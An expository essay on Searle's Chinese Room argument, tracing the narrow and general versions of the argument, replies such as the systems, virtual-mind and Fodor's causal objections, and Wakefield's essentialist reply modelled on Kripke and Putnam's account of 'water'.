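# The Chinese Room Argument, Essentialism and the Indeterminacy of Meaning

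## The thought experiment, the argument and the terms it uses

The Chinese room argument, in the philosophy of mind, opposes the idea that a computer could understand something just by running the right program. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published it in 1980 in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, alongside more than two dozen commentaries and his replies to them. It centres on a short story about a person who understands no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports that by the mid-1990s the computer scientist Pat Hayes had defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle, and that the psychologist Steven Pinker put the number of articles on the argument by then at well over a hundred.

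The dispute about rule books raises the more general question of what one must assume about meaning to deny that a program could understand. Perhaps one needs only a judgement about what one imaginary person would fail to understand. Or perhaps one needs a view about what makes a thought a thought about hamburgers, together with the claim that nothing in a program could do this. Searle's argument has one version that assumes less about meaning and one that assumes more, and much confusion in the debate comes from conflating them.

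### Schank's programs and strong AI

Searle directed his argument at the kind of program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s. These programs answered questions about short stories, including questions whose answers the stories left unstated. For example, a story might say that a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, any reader will answer no, though the story doesn't say. If the man is instead pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, any reader will answer yes. Schank's programs could give the same answers because his team had supplied them with a "script", a stock of information about what usually happens in restaurants.

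In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) distinguished weak AI from strong AI. He did not object to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind because psychologists can use programs to state hypotheses precisely and test them. On this view, a program that answers questions about hamburgers might help us work out how people do it. Strong AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer would thereby understand and have other mental states, so that the machine with the restaurant script literally understands that the man left his hamburger uneaten. As Searle defined it, strong AI also claims that the program explains how people understand stories.

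It is not entirely clear whether Schank himself believed in strong AI. Searle added a note saying that he was not attributing the view to Schank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1978 paper in which Schank wrote that his program SAM "understands stories", but explained that he meant only that SAM could build a linked causal chain representing what took place in each story. By 2015 he was saying that no computer can understand what you tell it. Searle found clearer proponents of strong AI in Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, who had written in 1963 that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as that of human beings. Searle did not want his argument to depend on the details of Schank's work, and meant it to apply to every program that simulates human mental life.

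### Inside the room

Searle tested a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the theory says all minds work. So he put himself in the place of the computer. Suppose someone locks an English speaker in a room. This person, the operator, knows no Chinese and might not even be able to tell Chinese writing from Japanese, or from meaningless squiggles.

People outside hand in a large batch of Chinese writing. Next they hand in a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which the operator follows to pass back particular Chinese symbols in response to particular symbols in that batch. The rules identify every symbol by its shape alone. In the radio lecture *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, Searle (1984) gave an example of what such a rule might be: the operator takes a "squiggle-squiggle"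 from one basket and puts it next to a "squoggle-squoggle" from another.

The people outside call the first batch the script, the second the story and the third the questions. They call the rule book the program and the symbols that come back out the answers. The operator never hears these names. If the story of the burned hamburger came in, in Chinese, with the question of whether the man ate it, the operator would follow the rules and hand out the Chinese for "no" without knowing that the text mentioned a man or a hamburger, or that it included a question.

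Searle then grants, for the sake of argument, that the programmers get so good at writing rules, and the operator so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell the room's answers from a native speaker's. The room would therefore pass the Turing test, which Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, proposed in 1950. Turing's proposal was that if a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation, we should grant that it is intelligent.

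Retellings often drop the second half of the story, in which the people outside also hand in stories and questions in English, and the operator answers these by reading them. To the people outside, the English and Chinese answers are equally good. But the operator knows that "hamburger" in the English story refers to hamburgers, and with the Chinese story knows only which shape to put after which. Since the person and the quality of the answers are the same in both cases, good answers are not enough to supply whatever the operator has in English and lacks in Chinese. Searle concluded that a program for producing such answers is not enough either.

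The idea that a person might do a computer's job without knowing what the job is predates Searle. In 1948 Turing wrote about a "paper machine" for playing chess, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a list of simple instructions in ordinary language for a human being to carry out. That person would write down strings such as "N–QB7" without needing to know that they were chess moves, or even that chess existed. Turing was optimistic about machine intelligence, but Searle drew the opposite conclusion from much the same set-up.

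Some of Searle's critics objected that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, and that there may often be no fact of the matter about whether someone understands something. Searle agreed but thought this was irrelevant to his argument. He understood English fully, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all. His argument depends only on clear cases of understanding and of not understanding, and the operator clearly doesn't understand Chinese.

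### The narrow argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the version closest to the story as a short argument against strong AI. To run or *implement* a program, here, is to go through its steps, as the operator does by hand and a computer does electrically. Slightly reworded, the argument goes:

1. If strong AI is true, then there is a program for Chinese, call it C, such that any system running C thereby comes to understand Chinese.
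2. The operator could run C without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The argument is valid. Premise 1 draws a consequence from strong AI and premise 2 denies that consequence, so if both are true, strong AI is false. But premise 1 requires only that *some* program would bring understanding with it, so premise 2 must hold for every program. Showing that the operator learns nothing from Schank's rules is not enough, since a better set of rules might produce understanding. This is why Searle insisted that he could have any formal program you like and still understand nothing.

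One imaginary case could refute strong AI only because the claim is so strong. Searle stressed in his lecture that its supporters think a computer running the right program *must* have thoughts, not just that it might, for all we know. They think this because they hold that running the right program is all there is to having thoughts. On this view, anything that ran the program would have a mind, even a computer built from old beer cans and powered by windmills. The claim is therefore false if anything could run the program without understanding.

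The narrow argument requires hardly any assumptions about meaning, and it contains no theory of what meaning is or where it comes from. It does rest on the assumptions that the operator, to whom it seems quite obvious that the Chinese means nothing, is right about that, and that the operator is the thing that ought to have understood. Many critics deny the second assumption on the grounds that the operator is only one part of a larger system. Both assumptions are about who understands and how we can tell, and someone could accept them without having any opinion about the nature of meaning.

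### Syntax, semantics and content

The more general version does need a vocabulary for meaning. The word "hamburger" has nine letters, begins with an h and comes before "hammer" in the dictionary. These are facts about its *syntax*, the properties, such as shape and place in an order, that a program uses to handle a symbol without regard to what it means. Using only such properties, a program could put a list of words in alphabetical order, or return the string "no" whenever "hamburger" appeared near "burned". When Searle calls a program "formal", he means that it works on symbols in this way.

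*Semantics* is what symbols or states mean, refer to or represent. For example, the word "hamburger" refers to a kind of food. The Chinese word for hamburger has a different shape but refers to the same food. The operator has only the shapes to go on and so has no way of discovering this.

Thoughts have something like semantics too. If a customer believes that the hamburger is burned, the belief is about a particular hamburger and represents it as burned. Philosophers call this aboutness *intentionality* (the word has no special connection with intending to do things). A state's *intentional content* is what the state is about and how it represents it. The customer might think of the same object as "my lunch" or as "that black thing on the plate", and these are different contents because they represent it differently. Some mental states have no intentional content. Searle's examples were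 undirected anxiety and depression, which are not about anything in particular. He also observed that a belief has no fixed form. The belief that it is raining is the same belief whether one expresses it in English or another language, so its identity cannot depend on the shape of any sentence.

Searle relied most on the remaining distinction, between derived and original intentionality. The word "hamburger" on a menu means what it does because people write it and read it that way; if English had developed differently, it might have meant a hat. The word has *derived intentionality* because its aboutness comes from the people who interpret it. The hungry customer's desire for a hamburger, by contrast, seems to be about hamburgers even if nobody interprets it or knows of it. A state that is about something in its own right has *original intentionality*, which Searle often called intrinsic.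 He held that mental states have their contents in this way, whatever any observer says about them.

He needed the distinction early, to answer an objection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, some of the first critics pointed out that the symbols in the room are Chinese writing and mean something whether or not the operator knows it. Searle answered that such meaning is derived and exists only in the minds of people like the Chinese speakers outside. In his view, the same is true of a computer's output, which means something to the people who program and use the machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects the distinction and holds that all intentionality is derived, including our own, because crediting anything with beliefs is just a useful way of predicting what it will do.

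### The general argument

In 1984 Searle gave the argument a form that mentions neither rooms nor Chinese:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

The claim that syntax does not *constitute* semantics means that meaning does not consist in handling shapes. The claim that it does not *suffice* for semantics means that handling shapes, however elaborately, does not guarantee any meaning. In his lecture of that year, Searle used only the shorter slogan that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. The fuller wording comes from a later article for general readers.

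If the general argument works, its victims include a good deal of the philosophy of mind. *Functionalism* is the view that what makes something a mental state of a certain kind is the causal role it plays, whatever material plays it, much as anything that holds a door open is a doorstop. A desire for a hamburger would be, roughly, whatever state arises from hunger and leads people who believe that the café sells hamburgers to go in and order one. *Computationalism* is the theory that mental states, including their contents, consist in computational states and processes. It is the form of functionalism on which the roles that matter are roles in a computation: the desire for a hamburger would be a certain state in the running of a certain program. If computationalism is true, then anything that runs the right program has the mental states that go with it, and strong AI is true as well. So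 whoever refutes strong AI refutes computationalism too. (The reverse does not hold. A program might be one way of getting a mind while human brains use another.)

Premise 1 is close to a definition, and few people on either side have wanted to deny that we think about things, as premise 2 requires. Premise 3 needs more support, and in the usual reading, which both encyclopedias share, the thought experiment is meant to provide it. The operator in the room has all the syntax but still lacks the semantics, so syntax cannot be enough for semantics.

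Searle described the room's role in supporting premise 3 somewhat inconsistently. In the lecture he called the premise "a conceptual truth" and said that the story reminds us of something we knew all along. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he introduced it as the point that the room had *demonstrated*, and a few lines later wrote that at one level it is true by definition. If the premise is true by definition, it needs no demonstration, and the room is an optional illustration. But if it does need demonstrating, we have to ask whether a story about one person can do that.

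The appeal to definitions is the weaker option, because two properties can be different even when one guarantees the other. Having three sides is not the same property as having three angles, but every polygon that has one has the other. Syntax and semantics may well differ by definition, as having nine letters differs from referring to a food. A computationalist can agree and still claim that a sufficiently rich pattern of operations on shapes brings meaning with it. Searle may be right that this claim is false, but he can't show that by appealing to a definition.

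The story of the room therefore has to support premise 3. In *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, the philosopher Michael Shaffer (2009) set out the reasoning in numbered steps and showed that the move from the story to premise 3 combines two claims. The first is that if the situation in the room is possible, the operator lacks the mental states that a native Chinese speaker has. The second is that if the operator lacks them, syntax is not sufficient for mental content. The story gives us good reason to accept the first claim, but the second covers every possible arrangement of symbols and rules, and one person's ignorance does not obviously establish it. Shaffer also pointed out that Searle cannot close this gap by saying it is a logical truth that syntax is insufficient, because his opponents dispute exactly that.

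Using the general argument to deny that a computer understands requires stronger assumptions. One must hold that thoughts have contents, and that purely formal processing could neither amount to having such contents nor guarantee them. The second claim is a substantial thesis about meaning. The picture of a puzzled English speaker among baskets of symbols makes it attractive but does not prove it.

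### What Searle does not claim

Searle held that a machine could think, though readers often take him to have argued the opposite. He said that obviously it could, since "we are precisely such machines." A brain is a physical system, and thinking is one of the things it does. He also saw no obstacle in principle to an artefact thinking. If engineers built something with a nervous system sufficiently like ours, they would have duplicated the causes of thought and could expect to duplicate the effects. Quite different materials might also work. He compared this to whether photosynthesis could take place with a chemistry other than that of chlorophyll, which is a question for experiment.

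Searle was even willing to say that a digital computer can think, if "digital computer" means anything that fits the description of some program, because he thought our brains fit any number of such descriptions. (He later came to think that whether something computes at all depends on an observer.) He denied that anything could understand *solely* because it runs the right program. A machine that runs a program might still understand, just as the operator understands English, but it would do so because of something other than the program.

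Searle believed that brains produce intentionality through their specific biology, just as they produce thirst, and that anything else with a mind would need causal powers equal to those the brain uses to produce intentionality. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to produce actual understanding. Neither the narrow nor the general argument against strong AI uses this account of brains as a premise, so one can accept either while thinking that Searle was wrong about biology.

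Searle also limited his conclusion by using the room to argue only against the claim that a program is *enough* for understanding. He admitted that he had not disproved the idea that programs play some part in how people understand stories, and said only that nobody had given him the slightest reason to believe it.

Wakefield (2003), in *The Chinese Room Argument Reconsidered*, argued that Searle's argument, as it stands, does not refute computationalism. He held that computationalism is a scientific theory of what content essentially is, and that our intuitions about a case as odd as the room cannot overturn such a theory. He then rebuilt the argument so that it does count against computationalism. In his version, a program does not determine which of several incompatible meanings its symbols have, so if human thoughts are definite enough to rule out the rival meanings, their contents cannot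 consist in running a program.

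## Replies about the man in the room

Before raising his own objection, Wakefield held that Searle's argument survives the replies already in print. Three well-known ones concern the premise that the operator could run the program without thereby coming to understand Chinese. One is that the operator doesn't really run the program, and another is that he does understand Chinese. The third is that he runs the program without understanding Chinese, but was never the one who was supposed to understand. If any of these replies is right, Searle's argument fails for a fairly shallow reason, which can be explained without a theory of meaning.

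### The operator as a part

Searle called the *systems reply* perhaps the most common one he had met, and associated it with Yale, where Schank worked. Its supporters agree that the man understands no Chinese. But they think he is only one part of the system that runs the program, and that the whole system, which includes the rule book and the papers, does understand it.

Ned Block (1995), in *The mind as the software of the brain*, describes the division of labour in more detail than Searle did. He supposes that the program is that of an actual Chinese speaker, printed in English in a library of numbered books. A number on a blackboard, say 17, records the system's state. When a slip of paper comes under the door, the operator takes down book 17 and looks up the squiggles on the slip. Following the book's instructions, he reads his scratch pad, changes some of the marks on it, writes certain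 squiggles on an output slip, and replaces the 17 on the blackboard with 193. He is doing the job of a computer's central processing unit (CPU), the chip that carries out instructions. The CPU is one of a computer's many components, and people who hope that computers will think one day don't expect it to do the thinking by itself.

Block splits the systems reply into a negative and a positive part. The negative part is that Searle can't infer from the operator's failure to understand Chinese that the system he belongs to doesn't understand it. Similarly, even if Bill has never sold uranium to North Korea, his company may have. The positive part is that the system does understand Chinese.

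The negative part is hard to fault. The philosopher Jack Copeland defended only this part, in his "logical reply", and took no position on whether the room understands anything. His example was a clerk who has no taxable assets in Japan but works for an organisation that might. Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, objects that organisations can have taxable assets only because company law sets them up to stand in for individuals, which has no parallel in the room. That's true, but Copeland only needs the example to show that an inference from part to whole can fail. Anyone who thinks the inference holds for understanding has to explain why.

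There is also some reason to think it isn't safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1984 thought experiment in which the philosopher David Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious. Each neuron notices neurotransmitters arriving and squirts some at its neighbours. The neurons would find it quite implausible that their squirting adds up to someone who understands English. They might even think only in Chinese, and Cole would still understand English. The neurons are in much the same position as the operator, and they are wrong about whether the whole they belong to understands English.

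The positive part needs more support, and Searle thought it was ridiculous. A letter in The New York Review of Books quotes his remark that only someone "in the grip of an ideology" could find it plausible that a person plus "bits of paper" might understand Chinese. Damper reports a better complaint from Searle, that supporters of the reply assume without argument that understanding arises at the level of the system. If we ask them how a man and some paper produce understanding, the obvious answer is that together they run the right program. But the two sides disagree about whether running the right program produces understanding.

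### Memorising the program

Searle's main answer was to suppose that the operator memorises the rules and the data and does all the calculations in his head. He could then leave the room and hold conversations in Chinese outdoors. He would be the whole system, but he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. Searle concluded that the system doesn't understand Chinese either.

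The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with the later idea that minds can extend beyond the head. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with memory loss who writes in notebooks what other people would remember. If Otto can keep an ability by moving information out of his head, the operator ought to be able to gain one by moving information into his. So if the operator and the books together understood Chinese, the operator should understand it once he has memorized the books. He doesn't, so it seems that the two together never understood it either.

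Block agrees that moving the books makes no difference, but thinks the understanding was there before and is still there. The other components remain, though they are harder to see. The operator once had to copy a mark from one piece of scratch paper to another, and now he must copy it from one mental scratch pad to another. If the original system understood Chinese, so does this one. There would then be two thinkers in one body: an English-speaking one who follows the rules, and a Chinese-speaking one who exists because the first is following them. The first would have no access to the thoughts of the second.

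To make this less mysterious, Block imagines that the operator runs the Chinese program as a nine-to-five job. From Monday morning he does only what the program dictates, apart from glancing at his watch. If someone addresses him in English, he might reply with a badly pronounced "No speak English", because the Chinese speaker whose program it is once memorised the phrase, and the operator might not recognise it as English. At five o'clock he stops and reacts to Chinese as any other monolingual English speaker would. The two thinkers are not on equal terms. If the operator quits to become a magician, the Chinese system disappears, whereas if the Chinese system decides to become a magician, it has to suspend its plans at five until the operator comes back to work.

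Programmers tend to find this picture natural. John McCarthy, in his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), wrote that he liked the version in which the man memorises the rules, because the man would be doing what computers do whenever they run an interpreter. An interpreter is a program that carries out the instructions of another program. It can run a chess program without containing any rules of chess itself, so we already have to distinguish what the interpreter can do from what the program it runs can do.

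Block disputes the inference from "the operator contains the whole system" to "whatever the system understands, the operator understands". He thinks Searle treats the operator's unawareness of the Chinese system's thoughts as evidence that the system has none, and he points out that in real cases of multiple personality, one personality is often unaware of another. This seems enough to defeat the inference, but it gives us little reason to believe in the second thinker. The personalities in the real cases all depend on an ordinary living brain, which everyone agrees can support thought, whereas Block's second thinker depends only on a program that somebody else carries out.

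Block acknowledges that we will think of the operator as implementing a second thinker to the extent that we find the symbol-manipulation theory of the mind plausible as an empirical theory. He also doubts that the Chinese system would be conscious. Searle held, for reasons unrelated to the room, that intentionality requires consciousness. If both are right, the Chinese system has no thoughts about hamburgers or anything else. But that would be a new argument, because the original has no premise about consciousness.

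Wakefield concluded that Block's reply does not refute Searle's argument. We can reconstruct a case for this conclusion by judging the whole scene directly, without inferring anything from the operator's ignorance. When we look at the man, the rules he has memorised and his mental scratch pads, we find shapes leading to other shapes and nothing that would make them mean anything to anyone. This judgement applies to the supposed second thinker as much as to the operator, so the example of Bill and his company doesn't affect it. Block could still say that the judgement is worth nothing if the theory is true, but that is an objection to relying on intuition, and it would apply equally if there were only one candidate for understanding.

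### One program, two people

Some critics think that even the systems reply misidentifies who understands Chinese. According to the *virtual-mind reply*, the understanding belongs to a new mind that the running program creates. This mind is virtual in the same sense as a video game character, who is neither the console nor the software. Marvin Minsky and, separately, Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher suggested this reply when Searle's paper first appeared. On this view, Searle misstated strong AI as the claim that any system running the right program understands Chinese. It should be the claim that running the program brings about understanding of Chinese, whoever has it.

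Cole developed this reply in the 1990s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he started by noting that Searle says little about the conversation, although Searle's conclusion is meant to cover programs that can talk about anything. Suppose someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is, where it lives and what it had for breakfast. The answers won't describe the operator. His memories, opinions and personality don't affect them, except that he has to be industrious. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than the operator.

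Cole then supposes that a single program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in the two languages express quite different memories and beliefs, and in each language the speaker denies knowing the other. Nobody can both know Korean and not know it, so if there are minds behind these answers, there must be two. Since one operator and one system produce both sets of answers, neither mind can be identical with the operator or the system. Cole concludes that minds are more abstract than the physical systems that realise them.

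Other philosophers reached similar positions. Tim Maudlin, in a 1989 paper mainly about whether a computer made of water buckets could be conscious, said that Searle had "done nothing to discount the possibility of simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities". Chalmers wrote in 1996 that the operator is a kind of demon who only helps carry out the causal process. He argued that the organisation that produces the demon's experiences is quite different from the one that produces the experience of understanding Chinese, so we can't infer anything about the rest of the system from what the demon is conscious of.

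Cole's argument identifies who would understand if anyone did, but leaves open whether anyone does. Incompatible answers are evidence of two characters. A novelist who writes letters in the voices of two feuding sisters also produces incompatible memories and beliefs, but we don't conclude that two new people exist. (The comparison isn't perfect, since the novelist understands the letters and the operator doesn't understand the answers.) The video game has the same problem. One of its characters can be brilliant and another stupid, but the brilliant one isn't a real person. To infer two minds from two characters, one must assume that a character really thinks if a program runs it in enough detail, and Searle's opponents were supposed to give us a reason to believe that.

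Making the system bigger doesn't help settle this. The physicist Roger Penrose imagined the population of India working through the program and found it very implausible that any disembodied understanding would result. Copeland considered a similar case, with many people sharing the work, and thought it made the fallacy of arguing from the parts to the whole even more glaring. The crowd does make it hard to believe that the system understands, as Penrose thought, but Copeland is right that this doesn't refute the claim.

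### The wrong kind of cause

Jerry Fodor, one of the main architects of the computational theory of mind, first replied to Searle in 1980. He conceded that running the brain's program is not sufficient for having beliefs, and proposed that causal links with the world supply what is missing. In 1991, in "Yin and Yang in the Chinese Room", he denied that the operator runs the brain's program at all.

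According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor wanted to define running a program so that each symbol must be the proximate cause of its effect, with nobody intervening. In the room, a squiggle leads to a squoggle only because a man looks at the squiggle, finds the rule and chooses to obey it. On that definition, the room is not running the machine that a Chinese speaker's brain runs, so a lack of understanding in the room could not show that such a machine lacks understanding.

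Philosophers call a causal chain deviant if it has the right beginning and end but connects them in the wrong way. Suppose the sensor in a smoke alarm is broken, but a neighbour presses the test button whenever he sees smoke. The alarm goes off when there is smoke and stays silent when there isn't, but it isn't detecting smoke. Fodor's operator is like the neighbour.

If Fodor is right, there may be no understanding anywhere in the room, as Searle claimed, but this doesn't count against strong AI. Fodor's reply would show only that Searle chose a bad test case, and it gives us no reason to think that any program understands anything.

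Searle thought this was perhaps the most desperate criticism he had heard. He took Fodor to be claiming that the man doesn't implement the steps of the program precisely because he sets out to implement them, and said that Fodor "offers no argument for this extraordinary claim." This seems mostly fair. During the Second World War, Turing wrote instructions in English for human "computers" who didn't need to know what the work was for. It would be odd to say that, because they followed his instructions on purpose, they didn't carry out his programs. And if nothing may come between one symbol and the next, it is unclear why the interpreters that McCarthy mentioned don't also disqualify many ordinary computers.

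Fodor could answer that he only cares about the kind of running that happens in brains, and that a theory of mind may count only certain kinds of causes. But then he needs to explain why this difference affects whether symbols mean anything. That is awkward for him because, on his own theory, what a system is made of doesn't matter so long as the right states follow one another.

Wakefield thought the argument survives this reply too, and again one can reconstruct a defence. Suppose the operator practises until he moves from shape to shape like a touch typist, without reading the rules or deciding anything. Or he could be replaced by a spring mechanism in which each shape triggers the next. The program now runs in a way that ought to satisfy Fodor, and it is hard to see how removing the man's deliberation could have given the shapes a meaning.

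This repair creates a problem for Searle, though. His story was attractive because someone inside the room could tell us that he understood nothing, and the springs can't do that. Searle faced the same difficulty when he imagined the man opening and closing valves in water pipes arranged like the neurons of a Chinese speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that his conclusion then rests on the intuition that waterworks don't understand things, rather than on the man's failure to understand.

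### Understanding without knowing it

Larry Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, doubts both that the operator could run the program and that he would fail to understand Chinese if he did. A person working on paper, Hauser says, would be far too slow to keep up a conversation, and a person working from memory would make so many mistakes that the output would almost certainly be garbage. These practical limits do little to weaken Searle's argument. Hauser grants in a note that if computationalists claim the right program would suffice for thought whatever the laws of nature were, a counterexample can violate the actual laws of nature.

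On the second point, Hauser suspects that anyone capable of such a superhuman feat would come to know what the symbols mean. Damper has a similar doubt, because he learned his multiplication tables by rote as a child and felt that he understood multiplication better the more he used them. The philosopher Tim Crane argued in 1991 that if Searle memorised the program and then went out to live among Chinese people, he would soon work out what the symbols meant. That is probably true, but Searle's premise is that the operator wouldn't understand Chinese *by* running the program. If he learns the word for hamburger by seeing what arrives when people say it, he is learning from what he observes rather than from the program.

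Hauser's more important claim is that the operator might understand Chinese without ever becoming aware of it. Normally, if I don't know any Chinese, I can tell that I don't, and so can anyone who tries to talk to me in it. Searle designed his story so that these two kinds of evidence conflict. The people outside have what Hauser considers overwhelming evidence that the man understands Chinese, while the man himself has no sense of understanding anything. Searle accepts the man's view, but functionalists don't give people's reports about their own minds that authority, and neither do behaviourists, who identify mental states with dispositions to behave in certain ways. Hauser therefore charges Searle with assuming a view of the mind that his opponents reject, and using it to decide an experiment that was supposed to refute them.

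The reply assumes that people can understand things unconsciously, and that the evidence from outside is strong enough to outweigh what the operator tells us about himself. The first assumption is modest enough, given how many schools of psychology posit unconscious mental states. The second is less convincing, because the evidence from outside is mixed. Suppose someone passes in a note in Chinese saying that the building is on fire. The operator might send back an excellent reply in Chinese, thanking the writer and promising to leave at once, and then stay in his chair. If we asked him in English what the note was about, he would say he had no idea. Even an observer who cared only about behaviour would have to take this into account.

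One could defend Wakefield's verdict on Hauser's reply as follows, though this is again a reconstruction. We usually credit people with unconscious knowledge because it helps explain what they do. But the operator's rule-following already explains his Chinese answers, and the rest of his behaviour is that of a man who knows no Chinese. Somebody who still wants to find understanding in the room would do better to appeal to Block's second thinker than to an operator who understands without realising it. Hauser, however, claims only that *perhaps* the operator understands, and that Searle has no neutral way to rule it out.

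Searle's fallback was that his argument doesn't depend on what the operator feels, because the story is only a reminder of a conceptual truth about syntax. Hauser answers that running a program involves more than syntax. A program stored on a disk has the same syntax as the same program running, but only the running program causes things to happen, and nobody believes the disk is thinking. This is a good point against the slogan that programs are purely formal, but not a very good one against the story, since the operator runs the program by carrying out every step.

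### A world where syntax is enough

Shaffer thinks that the usual versions of the systems reply are no better than Searle's appeal to logical truth. In one version, Searle's story is inconsistent, because anyone who handled the symbols just as a native speaker does would in some sense know Chinese. In the other, the story is consistent but the room understands. In both cases, the functionalist infers understanding from the fact that the processing has the same structure as a native speaker's. That inference is justified only if functionalism is true, so both versions beg the question. The charge seems right about the positive half of Block's reply. It doesn't apply to the negative half, or to Copeland's logical reply, because neither includes the claim that there is any understanding in the room.

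Shaffer's own proposal is to look at how strong a claim Searle needs. To conclude from the operator's ignorance that syntax is insufficient for meaning, Searle must hold that the second follows from the first in every possible world. A single possible world where the operator understands nothing but syntax is sufficient for meaning would be a counterexample. Shaffer describes a world just like ours except, perhaps, that it has a law of nature by which meaning emerges from sufficiently rich systems of syntax, somewhat as liquidity emerges in our world. An operator there whose rules were not quite rich enough would understand nothing, as in Searle's story, but richer syntax would be sufficient for meaning. Functionalists need only claim that such a world is possible, though Shaffer adds that it may in fact be ours. They don't have to say that anyone in the room understands Chinese.

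This avoids begging the question, but it may concede too much to Searle. In Shaffer's world, syntax produces meaning with the help of a special law. Without that law, the same symbols and rules would produce no meaning, so syntax *by itself* still wouldn't guarantee it. Searle could accept all of this. Hauser quotes him as granting that there is no "logically compelling reason" why computers could not also give off consciousness. Shaffer partly acknowledges the difficulty when he says that strong AI is less deflationary than it first appears, and that its success may depend on the details of emergence.

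Computationalists, moreover, believe that meaning is a kind of computation, not just something that computation causes. To defend their theory, they need a reason to think this is true even in a room where there seems to everyone to be no meaning, not just a possible world in which rich enough syntax happens to produce meaning.

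## The essentialist reply

Wakefield thinks computationalists have a good reason to ignore how the room seems to us, and so don't need to find anyone inside it who seems to understand Chinese. He argues that scientific theories of what something essentially is often have strange consequences in unusual cases. For example, the Earth doesn't seem to be moving, but this was a poor argument against Copernicus.

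### Three views called essentialism

The phrase "essentialism about meaning" can refer to at least three views, and one can accept some of them while rejecting others.

Wakefield's essentialism is the view that content is a kind of thing whose nature science can discover, as chemists discovered the nature of gold. People can recognise a belief about hamburgers without knowing what makes it one, just as jewellers could recognise gold before anyone knew about atomic structure. This view leaves open whether the nature of content is computational, as Wakefield takes computationalists to claim, or something else, such as biological.

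Searle is an essentialist in a different sense, because he thought that mental states have their contents intrinsically (the *intrinsic-content view*). Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer*, argued that since programs are purely formal and minds have "an intrinsic mental content", it follows immediately that a program by itself cannot constitute a mind. But this doesn't follow. Suppose that being in a certain computational state simply *is* having a belief about hamburgers. Then anything in that state has the belief whatever any observer says, which is all that the intrinsic-content view requires. To rule this out, Searle needs a further premise, such as his later claim that whether something computes at all depends on an observer. Without that premise, a computationalist can accept the intrinsic-content view and disagree with Searle only about which states have content. (Dennett couldn't,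 because he thinks that all intentionality is derived.)

The American philosopher W. V. Quine attacked the view that each expression has one definite meaning. He joked in 1951 that meaning is what essence becomes when it leaves the object and marries the word, and he later argued that rival translations of a language can fit everything its speakers say and do. Someone could agree with Quine and still be an essentialist in Wakefield's sense. Geologists can say what a mountain is without saying exactly where one ends, and content might likewise have a discoverable nature but be indefinite in some cases. Searle thought that the contents of his own thoughts were definite, and Wakefield makes a similar assumption when he reconstructs Searle's argument. But the essentialist reply requires only that content has a nature that science can discover.

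### How the word "water" works

The model for this kind of theory comes from Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970, and Hilary Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). Many philosophers had assumed that "water" applies to whatever fits a description in the speaker's mind, such as "the clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain and fills the lakes". Kripke and Putnam proposed that people use the word for the samples around them and for anything else with the same underlying nature. The description helps people find samples but doesn't determine what counts as water.

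Putnam supported this with a story about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical composition, which he abbreviated as XYZ. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. Putnam held that it isn't water, and that it wasn't water in 1750 either, when nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. So something can fit the description of water perfectly without being water.

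Computationalists need the converse, that something can be water without fitting the description. In a story John Locke told, a Dutch ambassador tells the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes gets so hard in cold weather that it would bear an elephant. The king replies that he is now sure the ambassador is lying. The king's intuitions about water came from a lifetime of experience, but only with warm water. Ice is H2O, so it is the same substance as the water in the king's rivers, however odd it would have looked to him.

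Kripke also argued that if water is H2O, then it is *necessarily* H2O, even though nobody could have learned this by thinking about the word. This is useful for defending strong AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt gave up what they called "logical strong AI", the thesis that a program that passes the Turing test necessarily understands. They defended only "empirical strong AI", the thesis that it is possible to program a computer that convincingly meets our ordinary criteria for understanding. An essentialist could instead propose that running the right program necessarily brings understanding, and that we can learn this only through research.

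That option gives no support to the Turing test. A machine that produced perfect answers by an entirely different process would be like the liquid on Twin Earth, which passes every casual test for water but isn't water. Essentialists have to care about how the answers are produced, and in this respect they are closer to Searle than to Turing.

### From water to content

We can apply the model to content in four steps:

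1. We pick out content by ordinary examples, such as a customer's belief that his hamburger is burned. The word "content" applies to whatever makes such states about things.
2. According to computationalism, the nature that these examples share is computational. The belief is about a hamburger because it is a certain state in the running of a certain program.
3. Anything else with the same nature also has content, however little it resembles a hungry customer.
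4. The room runs the right program. Therefore it has states with content, and something there understands Chinese.

In the first step, we use our intuitions to pick out the examples the theory is about. If a theory of content implied that ordinary people never have beliefs about food, we would conclude that it was about something else. But by the fourth step we are considering a case far from those examples, and our feeling that nothing in the room understands Chinese is like the king's feeling about hard water.

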